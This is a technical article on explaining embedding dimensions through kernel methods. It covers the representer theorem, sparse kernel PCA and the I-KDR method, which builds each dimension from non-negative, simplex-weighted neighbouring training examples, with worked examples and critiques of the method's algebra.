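# Explaining embedding dimensions as sparse, non-negative combinations of nearby training examples

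## Embeddings, kernels and the weights on training examples

An embedding is the list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes for an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a tissue sample. Models learn to give similar inputs similar lists, so other programs can search, group or classify the lists instead of the raw data. Each entry in the list is an embedding dimension. A dimension is best thought of as a function that takes an input and returns one number, called the dimension's activation on that input.

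The individual entries of an embedding rarely mean anything to a reader. If a photograph of a face scores 0.8 on dimension 7, nobody can tell from the number what about the face produced it. One remedy is to describe each dimension through training examples, the inputs the model learned from. If dimension 7 is built from only a few similar training photographs, all of the same person, a reader can name the dimension after that person. *Interpretable Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction and Feature Selection on the Manifold* (Hosseini and Hammer, 2019) turned this idea into a method, I-KDR, which builds each dimension from neighbouring examples. Kernel theory defines what it means to build a dimension from examples.

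### Kernels and feature spaces

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that takes two inputs and returns a score for their similarity. The usual example is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and the bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical inputs score 1, and inputs at distances of σ, 2σ and 3σ score 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. Which examples count as "nearby" therefore depends on the choice of σ. Das, Golatkar and Awate (2018), in *Sparse Kernel PCA for Outlier Detection*, set σ² to the average squared distance between pairs of training examples, so a pair at a typical distance scores about 0.61. With a much smaller σ, each example would score close to 0 with almost every other example.

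To be a kernel, a similarity score k must be symmetric, and for any finite set of inputs x_1, x_2, … and any real numbers c_1, c_2, …, the sum of c_s c_t k(x_s, x_t) over all pairs (s, t) must not be negative. Such a score equals an inner product between transformed versions of the two inputs: k(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩. The space that contains the transformed inputs φ(x) is called the feature space.

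*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the kernel is the square of the ordinary inner product of two inputs. This equals the inner product of the vectors (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) computed from each input, so the feature space has three dimensions. If the inputs are images of 16 × 16 pixels and the inner product is raised to the fifth power, the feature space has about ten billion dimensions. *Learning Reconstructive Embeddings in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces via the Representer Theorem* (Feito-Casares, Melgarejo-Meseguer and Rojo-Álvarez, 2026) notes that the feature space of the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many.

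Kernel methods don't need to compute φ(x) in such a space because they use only inner products, which k gives directly. Distances can also be computed from k: ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖² = k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x'). For the Gaussian kernel this equals 2 − 2k(x, x'), so two inputs are close in feature space exactly when their similarity is high.

For N training examples, the pairwise similarities form a table K with N rows and N columns, called the kernel matrix or Gram matrix. Its size grows with the square of N. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Schölkopf and colleagues saved computation by computing K from only 3,000 of their roughly 7,300 training images, which still gave nine million entries.

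### The representer theorem

In feature space a dimension corresponds to a direction w, and its activation on an input is f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. With infinitely many coordinates available, w could apparently be anything. The representer theorem rules most of this out. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved it for squared-error losses around 1970, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to a much wider class of training objectives. Under its conditions, the best w is always a weighted sum of the transformed training examples. Writing i for the dimension and s for the training example, this gives

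f_i(x) = Σ_s a_si k(x_s, x)

The value of dimension i on a new input is the sum of the input's similarities to all the training examples, each multiplied by that example's weight a_si. Each dimension has its own list of example weights.

The theorem requires the loss to depend on f only through its values on the training examples, and the objective to include a penalty that strictly increases with the length of w. To prove it, we split w into a weighted sum of the φ(x_s) and a remainder v perpendicular to all of them. Since ⟨v, φ(x_s)⟩ = 0 for every training example, removing v leaves the loss unchanged. But removing a nonzero v shortens w, which lowers the penalty, so v must be zero in any minimiser. If the penalty never decreases with length but can stay constant, a minimiser of the stated form still exists, but there may also be minimisers without that form.

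*Joint Embedding Self-Supervised Learning in the Kernel Regime* (Kiani, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to whole embeddings learned without labels, again with a penalty on length. Many embedding methods have no such penalty and instead require the directions to have length one and be perpendicular to each other. *Non-Parametric Representation Learning with Kernels* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2023) showed that the theorem can then fail. If the loss is lowest when the part of w within the span of the training examples is shorter than one, a component perpendicular to every example can make up the remaining length without raising the loss. Esser and colleagues prove that the formula holds for every solution exactly when the loss alone pushes the directions to full length within the span of the examples. Hosseini and Hammer avoid the issue by assuming the weighted-sum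 form from the start.

The formula applies to a neural network only through an approximation, because training changes the feature map φ along with w. For classifiers, Yeh and colleagues (2018) froze everything below the last layer and treated that layer as a linear model on the features it receives. The weight of each training example is then proportional to the gradient of the loss at that example, but this does not explain how the lower layers learned their features. In *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025) instead replace the whole network with a kernel computed from its gradients, the empirical neural tangent kernel. In *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out that this can involve four successive approximations for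 large networks, and that even a small error in the kernel can change which examples rank highest.

### Why the formula explains little on its own

The theorem allows any number of the weights to be nonzero, and each can be positive or negative. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), introduced by Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, illustrates this. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and kernel PCA does the same in feature space. It computes K, finds the eigenvectors of K (the lists a for which Ka is a multiple λa of a), rescales them, and uses each as the weight list of one dimension.

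The lists are so long because the weights satisfy Ka = λa. Entry t of Ka is Σ_s a_s k(x_s, x_t), which is the dimension's activation on training example t. Each example's weight is therefore its own activation divided by λ, so an example drops out of the list only if its activation is exactly zero, which almost never happens with real data.

Mixed signs are just as hard to avoid. The standard version of kernel PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average of the φ(x_s) from each of them. Every row of the centred matrix then adds up to zero, so every weight list with a non-zero eigenvalue also adds up to zero and must contain both positive and negative weights. Each such dimension measures similarity to one group of examples minus similarity to another. Setting aside a constant that the centring introduces, a value near zero could mean that the input resembles neither group or that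 it resembles both equally. Hosseini and Hammer add that examples from many different classes typically carry large weights in the same dimension, so the groups do not match the class labels.

One also can't simply look at the direction itself. A direction in pixel space is a picture, but many directions in feature space don't correspond to any input. Kernel PCA is harder to interpret in input space than some rival methods, as its inventors conceded.

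Kernel PCA can produce readable dimensions when the data are easy. In *Sparse Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Tipping ran it without centring on 90 points in three tight, well-separated clusters, and each of the first three dimensions picked out one cluster. Evaluating any dimension on a new point still required comparing that point with all 90 examples.

Sparse kernel PCA, a family of methods that set most of the weights to zero, was originally developed more to reduce this computation than to provide explanations. Tipping approximates the spread of the data in feature space with a small weighted subset of the examples. On the three clusters, 9 of the 90 points gave much the same dimensions as all 90. On a diabetes data set, using 40 of 200 patients made the reconstruction slightly worse, but a classifier that used the resulting dimensions made marginally fewer errors on average. All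 the dimensions use the same subset, however. In the cluster experiment, nine dimensions share nine examples and differ only in their weights on those examples, so readers cannot identify a dimension from its list of examples alone.

Das and colleagues give each dimension its own list of training examples. They add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with 3,000 images of the digit zero as training data, each dimension kept an average of 3.35% of the examples, or about 100. On a set of 300 apple photographs, the average was 11.07%, or about 33. The sparse version was slightly worse than full kernel PCA at telling zeros from other digits, scoring 0.974 against 0.986 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

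They argue that such short lists can work because, with a Gaussian kernel, two training examples that lie very close together have nearly the same similarity to any third point. Deleting the first and adding its weight to the second therefore hardly changes the function. This allows shorter lists, but it also makes the choice between near-duplicates somewhat arbitrary, so the neighbourhood a list points to seems a safer basis for an explanation than the particular example that represents it.

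Short lists of training examples still mix classes. Das and colleagues could not have observed this, because they trained on one class at a time to detect outliers. Hosseini and Hammer ran the same method on eight data sets with at least two classes each and added up the weights by class. The class with the most weight held on average between 0.64 and 0.82 of a dimension's total, depending on the data set. The 0.64 occurred on more than one data set, including a set of sonar recordings with only two classes, where an even mixture would give 0.5. Mixing is to be expected, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, not on whether the examples that keep them resemble each other or share a label.

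### Dimensions and inputs, weights and activations

Two distinctions are easy to blur, and blurring them makes results look more comparable than they are.

Explaining a dimension is a different task from explaining an input. The explanation of dimension i is its list of weights a_1i, a_2i, …, which is the same for every input. Explaining why a particular photograph received its embedding requires a list specific to that photograph. Feito-Casares and colleagues, for example, give this second type of explanation by rebuilding each example in feature space as a weighted sum of the other examples. The representer formula connects the two tasks because it splits the activation on x into terms a_si k(x_s, x), one per training example. Even an example with a large weight contributes little to the activation on an input it does not resemble. Zarvandi and colleagues rank examples by a product of this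 form, multiplying the example's similarity to the input by the amount its weights moved during training, taken over all dimensions together. The ranking is specific to the input and does not show what any one dimension means.

The other distinction is between the weight of an example in a dimension and the activation of the dimension on that example. Suppose a dimension puts weight 0.5 on each of two training examples and none on a third, which lies exactly halfway between them. Let the Gaussian similarity between the middle example and each end be 0.9. The two ends are twice as far apart, so their similarity to each other is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The activation on either end is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.83, while on the middle example it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90, so the example with no weight activates the dimension most. If the middle example belongs to another class, naming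 the dimension after its weights will give a different name from naming it after its strongest activations. In kernel PCA, weights and activations are proportional on the training examples, but for most other ways of choosing weights they are not.

The weights in both kinds of list, for dimensions and for inputs, can be put under the simplex constraint, meaning that they must be non-negative and sum to one. Each weight can then be read as a share of the whole, and a dimension is a weighted average of similarities to its examples.

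## The I-KDR method: building each dimension from neighbouring examples

Hosseini and Hammer, both at Bielefeld University, presented I-KDR (interpretable kernel dimensionality reduction) at a machine-learning conference in Würzburg in September 2019. The method starts from the formula f_i(x) = Σ_s a_si k(x_s, x) and looks for weights a_si that build each dimension from neighbouring training examples, mostly of one class. *Solving Interpretable Kernel Dimension Reduction* (2019) describes a different method with almost the same name, IKDR, which explains dimensions through the original features instead of through examples.

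Most of I-KDR's techniques came from the group's work on sparse coding, which rewrites each input as a weighted sum of a few reference items. *Non-Negative Kernel Sparse Coding for the Classification of Motion Data* (Hosseini, Hülsmann and colleagues, 2019) used non-negative weights. *Non-Negative Local Sparse Coding for Subspace Clustering* (Hosseini and Hammer, 2019) also made the weights sum to one, so each input became a weighted average of other inputs. I-KDR applies the same constraints to the dimensions.

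### The objective

I-KDR takes N labelled training examples, a kernel and a chosen number of dimensions. It then searches for the weights that minimise

J_within + λ J_between + μ J_local

under the simplex constraint: a_si ≥ 0 for every example s and dimension i, and Σ_s a_si = 1 for every i. The constants λ and μ control how much the second and third terms count. Hosseini and Hammer chose them by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out parts of the training data.

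The locality penalty is

J_local = ½ Σ_i Σ_s,t a_si a_ti ‖φ(x_s) − φ(x_t)‖²

For every pair of examples, the penalty multiplies their weights in a dimension by their squared distance in feature space. A pair adds a large penalty only if both examples have large weights and lie far apart. Suppose a dimension puts weight 0.5 on each of two examples. With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty is 0.05 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.45 if it is 0.1. The formula contains no class labels, so two close neighbours from different classes are penalised as little as two from the same class.

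Labels enter through the other two terms. Writing f(x) for the whole embedding of x, the between-class term is

J_between = Σ ⟨f(x_s), f(x_t)⟩, summed over all pairs (s, t) from different classes

With a Gaussian kernel and non-negative weights, every activation is positive, so the inner product of two embeddings is small only if no dimension has a high activation for both inputs. Two examples with embeddings (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) add 0.16 to the sum, while two examples that are both at (0.5, 0.5) add 0.5. Minimising the term therefore pushes different classes towards different dimensions. The term could also fall in a less useful way, if a dimension puts its weight on outliers that resemble almost nothing else and its activations are therefore low everywhere.

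The within-class term works against that outcome. Let p_ti be the share of dimension i's weight that lies on examples of the same class as x_t. Then

J_within = Σ_t (Σ_i p_ti f_i(x_t) − 1)²

The inner sum adds up the activations of x_t, each multiplied by the fraction of that dimension's weight that comes from x_t's own class. Suppose x_t activates one dimension at 0.8, with 90% of its weight from x_t's class, and another at 0.3, with 10% from that class. The inner sum is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and the loss is (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.06. If only half of the first dimension's weight came from x_t's class, the sum would drop to 0.43 and the loss would rise to 0.32.

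Hosseini and Hammer argue that this makes each example activate nearby dimensions built from its own class. When a dimension responds strongly to x_t, raising p_ti lowers the cost. Because the weights sum to one, x_t's class can gain weight only if other classes lose it. Moving weight towards examples that resemble x_t also lowers the cost, since it raises f_i(x_t).

The argument holds only while the inner sum is below 1. If x_t activates four dimensions at 0.4 each and all four draw only on its class, the sum is 1.6 and the cost is 0.36. Moving three-eighths of each dimension's weight to another class would bring the sum back to 1 if the activations stayed the same. The within-class term would then favour mixed dimensions, and only the other two terms could prevent the mixing. The cost also falls if the four dimensions spread out over different parts of the class, which is more useful. A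 user who requests many dimensions for few classes should check whether the dimensions have mixed classes or spread out within them.

None of the terms forces all members of a class to have the same embedding. Photographs of one person in daylight and at night can activate different dimensions, as long as each photograph has some dimension of its own class to activate. Hosseini and Hammer contrast this with kernel Fisher discriminant analysis, an older supervised method that separates classes while constraining the overall spread within each class. They note that this constraint can make classes overlap in the embedding when a class consists of several distinct clusters.

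### Why the dimensions should match classes

The argument that dimensions can be interpreted in terms of classes assumes that nearby examples usually have the same label, which Hosseini and Hammer call smooth labelling. If so, a dimension built from neighbours will draw mostly on examples from one class, and more specifically from one sub-group of that class, even though the locality penalty doesn't use labels.

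Hosseini and Hammer gave a more exact version in their clustering paper. They link each example to its nearest neighbours and require that, for some neighbourhood size, links within classes outnumber links between classes. But a bare majority is too weak a condition for naming dimensions. Suppose a dimension spreads its weight equally over one example and its nine nearest neighbours. If 90% of neighbours share the example's label, examples from that class carry 91% of the weight on average. If only 60% do, the class's share falls to 64%, and a name taken from the class would leave out more than a third of the weight.

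I-KDR can do better than these averages because it can place its dimensions in the interior of a class, which is purer than the border. However, examples on the border still count in J_within. If they only weakly resemble the interior of their class, shifting some weight towards the border, where the neighbours are mixed, can reduce their contribution to J_within.

*Interpretable Multiple-Kernel Prototype Learning for Discriminative Representation and Feature Selection* (Hosseini and Hammer, 2019) addresses this problem in a sister method, IMKPL, which represents classes by prototypes, each a non-negative combination of training examples. The paper explains that when classes overlap considerably, a prototype gets large weights in more than one class. IMKPL counters this by using labels in its distances. When one example helps to reconstruct another of the same class, the penalty is their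 squared distance in feature space, but when the classes differ, the penalty is always 2. For a Gaussian kernel, no squared distance exceeds 2, so a close neighbour with the wrong label is penalised as much as an example infinitely far away.

IMKPL also penalises each prototype's weights, summed within each class and then over all classes. Since every example belongs to one class, this sum is the prototype's total weight, regardless of labels. IMKPL fixes each prototype's length in feature space at one, and with a Gaussian kernel a smaller total weight can reach that length only if the examples lie closer together. The penalty therefore favours prototypes built from nearby examples, so this remedy, too, relies on neighbours sharing a label.

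The assumption also fails if the kernel does not reflect what separates the classes. For example, a kernel that compares raw pixels might score two faces under the same lighting as more similar than two photographs of the same person. The locality penalty would then favour combining faces with similar lighting, and a perfectly local dimension could combine photographs of a dozen people. The label terms can move weight between examples, but with a single fixed kernel they cannot change which examples are close.

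I-KDR uses the kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/δ). Hosseini and Hammer define the bandwidth δ as the average distance between training examples, whereas IMKPL uses the average squared distance. With the unsquared distance, converting the features from metres to centimetres multiplies the exponent by 100 and can reduce moderate similarities to nearly zero. A reimplementation should probably use the squared distance or standardise the features first.

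### Fitting the weights

Minimising the objective directly is hard because J_within multiplies weights by activations, which depend on the weights, and squares the result. The problem is non-convex, so a search can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Hosseini and Hammer split the problem into easier pieces using two slack variables, which are extra tables of numbers that stand in for parts of the formula.

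Let A be the table of weights, with one row per training example and one column per dimension. The slack variable Γ stands for AᵀK, the embeddings of all training examples, and the slack variable S stands for AΓ. For each input x_t, AΓ contains a list with one entry per training example. This list is the sum of each dimension's weights multiplied by that dimension's activation on x_t. The entries for x_t's own class add up to the inner sum in J_within. The penalties τ‖S − AΓ‖² and ζ‖Γ − AᵀK‖² keep S close to AΓ and Γ close to AᵀK.

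The algorithm starts from random weights, with each column scaled to sum to one, then updates one table at a time while holding the others fixed. It first sets the embeddings to Γ = AᵀK. This is the best choice of Γ only if ζ is much larger than τ, because it ignores the penalty weighted by τ.

Next it solves for S directly with a formula. If x_t's class has n members and the inner sum for x_t is z, the formula adds (1 − z)/(n + 1) to the entry of every member of the class. With z = 0.75 and n = 9, each entry rises by 0.025, and the sum becomes 0.975. The step thus sets a target closer to 1 for the update of A.

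That update uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for constrained problems. ADMM keeps two copies of the weights. It fits one copy to the objective without requiring the weights to be non-negative, and sets any negative entries in the other to zero. Correction terms called multipliers accumulate two errors, the difference between the copies and the difference between each column's sum and one, until both errors are close to zero. The published equations swap the updates of the two multipliers, so anyone coding from the paper needs to swap them back. In this step, Hosseini and Hammer also replace J_local with a matrix expression that does not equal the double sum above.

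The between-class term in this step's objective is not convex, although Hosseini and Hammer describe the objective as a sum of convex parts, which would mean that ADMM can find its best solution. They had already pointed out the problem for a term with the same matrix of class differences in *Confident Kernel Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning* (2019), where they added a quadratic term to fix it. In I-KDR, the penalty with ζ can serve the same purpose. A short calculation shows that the step is convex whenever ζ is at least λ times the number of examples in the largest class. Hosseini and Hammer require ζ only to be "large enough" for the slack variables.

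Even with a convex weight update, the overall problem is non-convex, so different random starts may produce different dimensions. It seems wise to fit the model several times and check that similar groups of examples recur before relying on the names given to dimensions.

### The cost of many examples

Hosseini and Hammer estimate that updating S takes time roughly proportional to N⁴ because they invert an N × N matrix for each example. They do this only once, before the iterations begin. The inversion is unnecessary because each matrix is the identity plus a block of ones for one class, which leads to the simple formula above. The remaining computation is mostly multiplication by the kernel matrix, which takes time proportional to N² times the number of dimensions in each iteration.

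Memory also grows with N². The largest data set used, 4,852 newsgroup posts, gives a kernel matrix of about 24 million entries, which is easy to store. A million examples would give a trillion entries, or eight terabytes at eight bytes each. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes the usual trade-off for kernel ridge regression, a related method for predicting numbers. Recomputing the entries of K as needed makes memory grow only in proportion to N, but it makes every iteration much slower.

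Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *BLOKS*, note that exact kernel ridge regression still takes too much time and memory for large data sets. Their solver uses a Nyström approximation, which replaces the full model with one that has fewer free parameters. In a common version, only a subset of the training examples can have non-zero weights. Adapting I-KDR in this way would reduce the time and memory it needs, but the explanation of a dimension could then include only examples from that subset, even if others represented the dimension better.

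### Choosing features with several kernels

I-KDR can also learn which features of the data to use. The user supplies several kernels k_1, k_2, …, for example one for each feature or one for each way of describing an image, and the algorithm combines them:

k(x, x') = Σ_m β_m k_m(x, x'), with β_m ≥ 0 and Σ_m β_m = 1

The weight β_m measures the relative importance of kernel m, and features with zero weight drop out. In each round, after updating A, the algorithm updates the β_m by quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Kernels gain weight if they place the examples of each dimension close together and make different classes activate different dimensions. I-KDR can therefore correct a poor measure of similarity, which it cannot do with a single kernel.

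Requiring the kernel weights to sum to one tends to set many of them to zero. *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) compared this constraint with others in image classification. Raising each weight to a power p > 1 and limiting the sum of the results left few weights at zero, and the weights became more equal as p grew.

A feature with zero weight may still be relevant, because another feature may carry the same information. Hosseini and Hammer tested IMKPL, which weights kernels in a similar way, on artificial time series with nine features and four classes. The seventh feature was nearly a copy of the sixth, and the last two were the same in every class. IMKPL classified every series correctly using only the third, fourth and sixth features. It dropped the last two because they did not distinguish the classes, and the seventh because the sixth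 already carried the same information.

Combining kernels also changes what "nearby" means. An ordinary Gaussian kernel on all features gives a low score to two inputs that differ greatly in even one feature. In a weighted sum of one-feature kernels, each feature on which they agree still raises their score. All dimensions share the same weights β, so these show which features matter to the embedding as a whole, but not which define a particular dimension.

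Using one kernel per feature can require a lot of computation. Hosseini and Hammer's estimate of the running time assumes far fewer kernels than examples, but six of their eight data sets have more features than examples. One of them, a gene-expression set, has 22,283 features and 85 examples. The quadratic program for its kernel weights involves a matrix of nearly 500 million entries, while a kernel matrix for the 85 examples has only 7,225.

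### Embedding a new input and naming a dimension

After training, I-KDR can embed a new input without a label or further optimisation. It evaluates the formula for f_i(x), comparing the input only with the training examples that have non-zero weight. IMKPL, by contrast, has to solve a small optimisation problem for every new input.

To read a dimension, a user sorts its training examples by weight and looks at those at the top. The user then adds up the weights by class. If H is the table that records which example belongs to which class, the product HA gives these totals for all dimensions at once. Here is an invented dimension from a model of faces, with the similarities of two new photographs to its examples:

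| Training example | Weight | Similarity to photo P | Similarity to photo Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, lit from the left | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Anna, lit from the left, smiling | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Anna, lit from the left, with glasses | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben, lit from the left | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Anna's photographs hold 0.90 of the weight and Ben's 0.10, so the user might name the dimension "Anna, lit from the left". The class totals supply only "Anna", and the user has to add "lit from the left" by noticing what the examples have in common.

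Photo P has an activation of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.79, almost all of it from Anna's photographs, so the name fits. Photo Q shows Ben and has an activation of 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36. Three-quarters of that value comes from Anna's photographs, though Q resembles each of them only weakly. A middling activation is therefore not partial evidence that a photograph shows Anna.

Class names are often not enough to tell dimensions apart, because a class can have several dimensions. I-KDR does not fix how many, and neither does IMKPL. On recordings of ten human actions, IMKPL assigned eight of its 50 prototypes to "pick up" and eight to "carry", two classes that overlap heavily with others, but only two each to the compact classes "sit down" and "stand up". A user would have to inspect the examples to learn how the eight "carry" prototypes differ.

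The lists can also be long. IMKPL caps each prototype at 5 to 20 examples, depending on the data set, but I-KDR does not limit the number of examples in a dimension. If a user looks only at the top ten, it helps to report their combined weight too. They describe the dimension well if they hold 95% of the weight, but may give a misleading picture of the rest if they hold only 30%.

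## Theory: what non-negativity, the sum constraint and the locality penalty do

I-KDR does not limit the number of training examples in a dimension, so that number depends on how the constraints and the locality penalty act on the weights. Some algebra shows that the sum constraint does not by itself push some weights towards zero, although Hosseini and Hammer say it does. It also shows that the two formulas their paper gives for the locality penalty have nearly opposite effects on the number of examples.

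### Non-negative weights cannot cancel

The activation of a dimension, f(x) = Σ_s a_s k(x_s, x), has one term per training example. In kernel PCA, positive and negative terms can cancel, so the activation can be near zero even when the input is similar to the examples.

With non-negative weights and a kernel that is never negative, such as the Gaussian, no term falls below zero. Each term is then at most f(x), which gives

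k(x_s, x) ≤ f(x) / a_s

If an example has a weight of 0.4 and the activation is 0.04, the input's similarity to that example is at most 0.1. A low activation therefore means the input resembles none of the heavily weighted examples.

The sum constraint makes f(x) a weighted average of similarities, so f(x) can't exceed the largest of them. If the activation is 0.8, at least one example on the list has a similarity of 0.8 or more to the input. Without the constraint, eight examples, each with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.1, could produce the same activation.

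The guarantee for high activations holds for any kernel, but the one for low activations needs a non-negative kernel. An ordinary inner product and the centred kernel in standard kernel PCA can both be negative, so terms can cancel even if every weight is positive.

Concept factorization, an older clustering method, also uses non-negative weights to build its components from training examples. *Flexible Auto-weighted Local-coordinate Concept Factorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a "non-subtractive combination of parts to form a whole".

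The locality penalty would not work without non-negativity. For two examples at a squared distance of 1.6 with weights 1.5 and −0.5, the penalty is 1.5 × (−0.5) × 1.6 = −1.2. Weights of 2.5 and −1.5 lower it to −6, and it has no lower bound. Minimising the penalty would then favour distant examples with large weights of opposite sign.

### Where zero weights come from

The usual way to get short lists is an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the objective. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains its effect in the simplest case, where the items that receive weights are perpendicular. The penalty moves weights towards zero by λ and sets any weight with an absolute value below λ to exactly zero. With λ = 0.2, the weights (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) become (0.5, 0.2, 0), and their sum falls from 1.2 to 0.7.

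Under the simplex constraint, every allowed list has an ℓ1 norm of 1, so the ℓ1 penalty adds the same constant λ to all of them and doesn't affect which list is best. In the example, the allowed list closest to (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) is about (0.63, 0.33, 0.03) for any λ. *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) describes this problem for statistical estimation in general.

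The simplex constraint can still lead to zeros because of its shape, which for three examples is a triangle of allowed lists. At a corner, all the weight is on one example. Along an edge between corners, one example has zero weight, and in the interior all three have positive weight. If the first weight in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the closest allowed list would be (0.75, 0.25, 0), which lies on an edge. The rest of the objective determines whether the best list lies at a corner, on an edge or in the interior.

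Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging*, give some evidence of how much the constraint does alone. They put simplex weights on the members of an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together, and tried to remove as many members as possible. In eight classification tests, a version with an ℓ1 penalty removed 0% to 16% of the models. Replacing that penalty with −λ Σ_s a_s², which is lowest at the corners of the simplex, removed 68% to 89%, but sometimes made the predictions worse. On one data set, this version kept 26 of 100 decision trees, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.5%.

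Li and colleagues prove that no convex penalty can promote sparsity under the simplex constraint. A function is convex if its value at an average of several points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. If a penalty treats all examples alike, it has the same value at every corner of the simplex, where one example has all the weight. Equal weights are the average of the corners, so if the penalty is also convex, it is no larger for equal weights than for a single example.

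As a simple alternative, they also suggest fitting the weights under the simplex constraint without a sparsity penalty, then deleting those below a threshold. In their experiments, fitting under the constraint gave considerably smaller errors than fitting with an ℓ1 penalty and no sum constraint, then rescaling the result. A user of I-KDR could also shorten its lists with a threshold, though this would change the activations slightly.

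### The locality penalty as a variance

The locality penalty for one dimension is ½ Σ_s,t a_s a_t ‖φ(x_s) − φ(x_t)‖². Writing K_st for k(x_s, x_t), the squared distance is K_ss + K_tt − 2K_st. Because the weights sum to one, the penalty simplifies to

V(a) = Σ_s a_s K_ss − aᵀKa

where aᵀKa stands for Σ_s,t a_s a_t K_st. Let m = Σ_s a_s φ(x_s) be the weighted mean of the examples in feature space. Then aᵀKa = ‖m‖², and V(a) is also equal to Σ_s a_s ‖φ(x_s) − m‖², the weighted variance of the examples around their mean.

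This function is concave because its first part is linear in the weights and the kernel condition makes the subtracted term, aᵀKa, convex. V is zero when one example has all the weight and positive when examples at different places in feature space share it. Minimizing the penalty alone therefore selects a single example, and every example gives the same minimum. The other terms of I-KDR have to determine which example a dimension starts from and which others join it.

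We can work out what it costs to add an example. Suppose an example at a squared distance D from m takes a share ε of the weight, and the others shrink in proportion. The variance becomes

(1 − ε)V + ε(1 − ε)D

If the dimension starts with a single example, V is zero and the penalty initially grows at the rate D. With a Gaussian kernel, D is 0.2 for a neighbour at similarity 0.9 and 1.6 for an example at similarity 0.2, so the penalty initially grows eight times as fast for the distant example. That example receives weight only if the other terms of the objective fall fast enough to offset the penalty, which therefore works like an ℓ1 threshold that rises with distance.

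Once a dimension has several examples, adding another can also lower the penalty. This happens when D is smaller than V, meaning that the new example is closer to the mean than the existing ones typically are. A list can therefore grow considerably as long as each new example meets this condition.

The penalty limits how spread out the examples are much more than it limits their number. If n examples have equal weights and every pair has similarity r, the variance under a Gaussian kernel is (1 − 1/n)(1 − r). Two examples at similarity 0.8 have a variance of 0.100, while a hundred examples at similarity 0.9 have a variance of 0.099. The penalty approaches 1 − Σ_s a_s², which is the penalty of Madiraju and Madiraju up to constants, only when the examples hardly resemble each other. In a dense region of the data, I-KDR could therefore produce a long list of near-duplicates even with the variance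 as its penalty. The dimension might still be easy to name, but it would not be a combination of only a few examples.

With a Gaussian kernel, V also equals 1 − ‖m‖², and m is the direction w that defines the dimension. The penalty therefore decreases as w gets longer, but the representer theorem requires a penalty that increases with the length of w. The theorem thus does not support I-KDR's weighted-sum form.

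### A second formula with a different effect

The matrix expression that replaces the double sum in I-KDR's algorithm is aᵀ(diag(K1) − K)a. Here diag(K1) is a table with the row sums of K on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting K gives what graph theory calls a Laplacian, and a standard identity turns the expression into

½ Σ_s,t K_st (a_s − a_t)²

This is not the variance. The double sum is high when distant examples both have large weights. The matrix form multiplies the difference between two weights by the similarity of the examples, so it is high when similar examples have unequal weights.

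A Laplacian can express the variance, but its entries have to come from the products a_s a_t instead of the similarities. Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *K-Deep Simplex*, which represents inputs by weighted averages of nearby reference points. Its locality penalty uses a Laplacian that changes with the weights, and they contrast this with earlier methods that compute a fixed Laplacian from the similarities of the data.

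A small example shows how much the two formulas differ. Let examples 1 and 2 belong to one class and have a similarity of 0.9. Example 3 belongs to another class and has a similarity of 0.2 to both.

| Weights on examples 1, 2, 3 | Variance | Matrix form |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.378 | 0 |
| ½, 0, ½ | 0.4 | 0.275 |

Both penalties are lower for the pair from one class than for the mixed pair, as intended. They differ on the other two lists, since the variance is lowest for a single example and the matrix form is lowest for equal weights on everything. If the matrix form were used alone, every dimension would become the same average over the whole training set, and its class totals would reflect only how common each class is.

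The matrix form can still lead to recognisable dimensions if the data form separate clusters. Suppose there are two clusters of ten examples, with similarities of 0.9 within clusters and 0.01 between them. Equal weights on one whole cluster give a penalty of 0.01, compared with about 0.46 for equal weights on five examples from each cluster and 8.2 for a single example. The matrix form thus gives lower penalties to lists that include all of a cluster or none of it. Equal weights on all twenty examples reduce the penalty to 0, but the label terms can overcome a difference of 0.01. A dimension based on one cluster would be easy to name after its class, but its list would be as long as the cluster.

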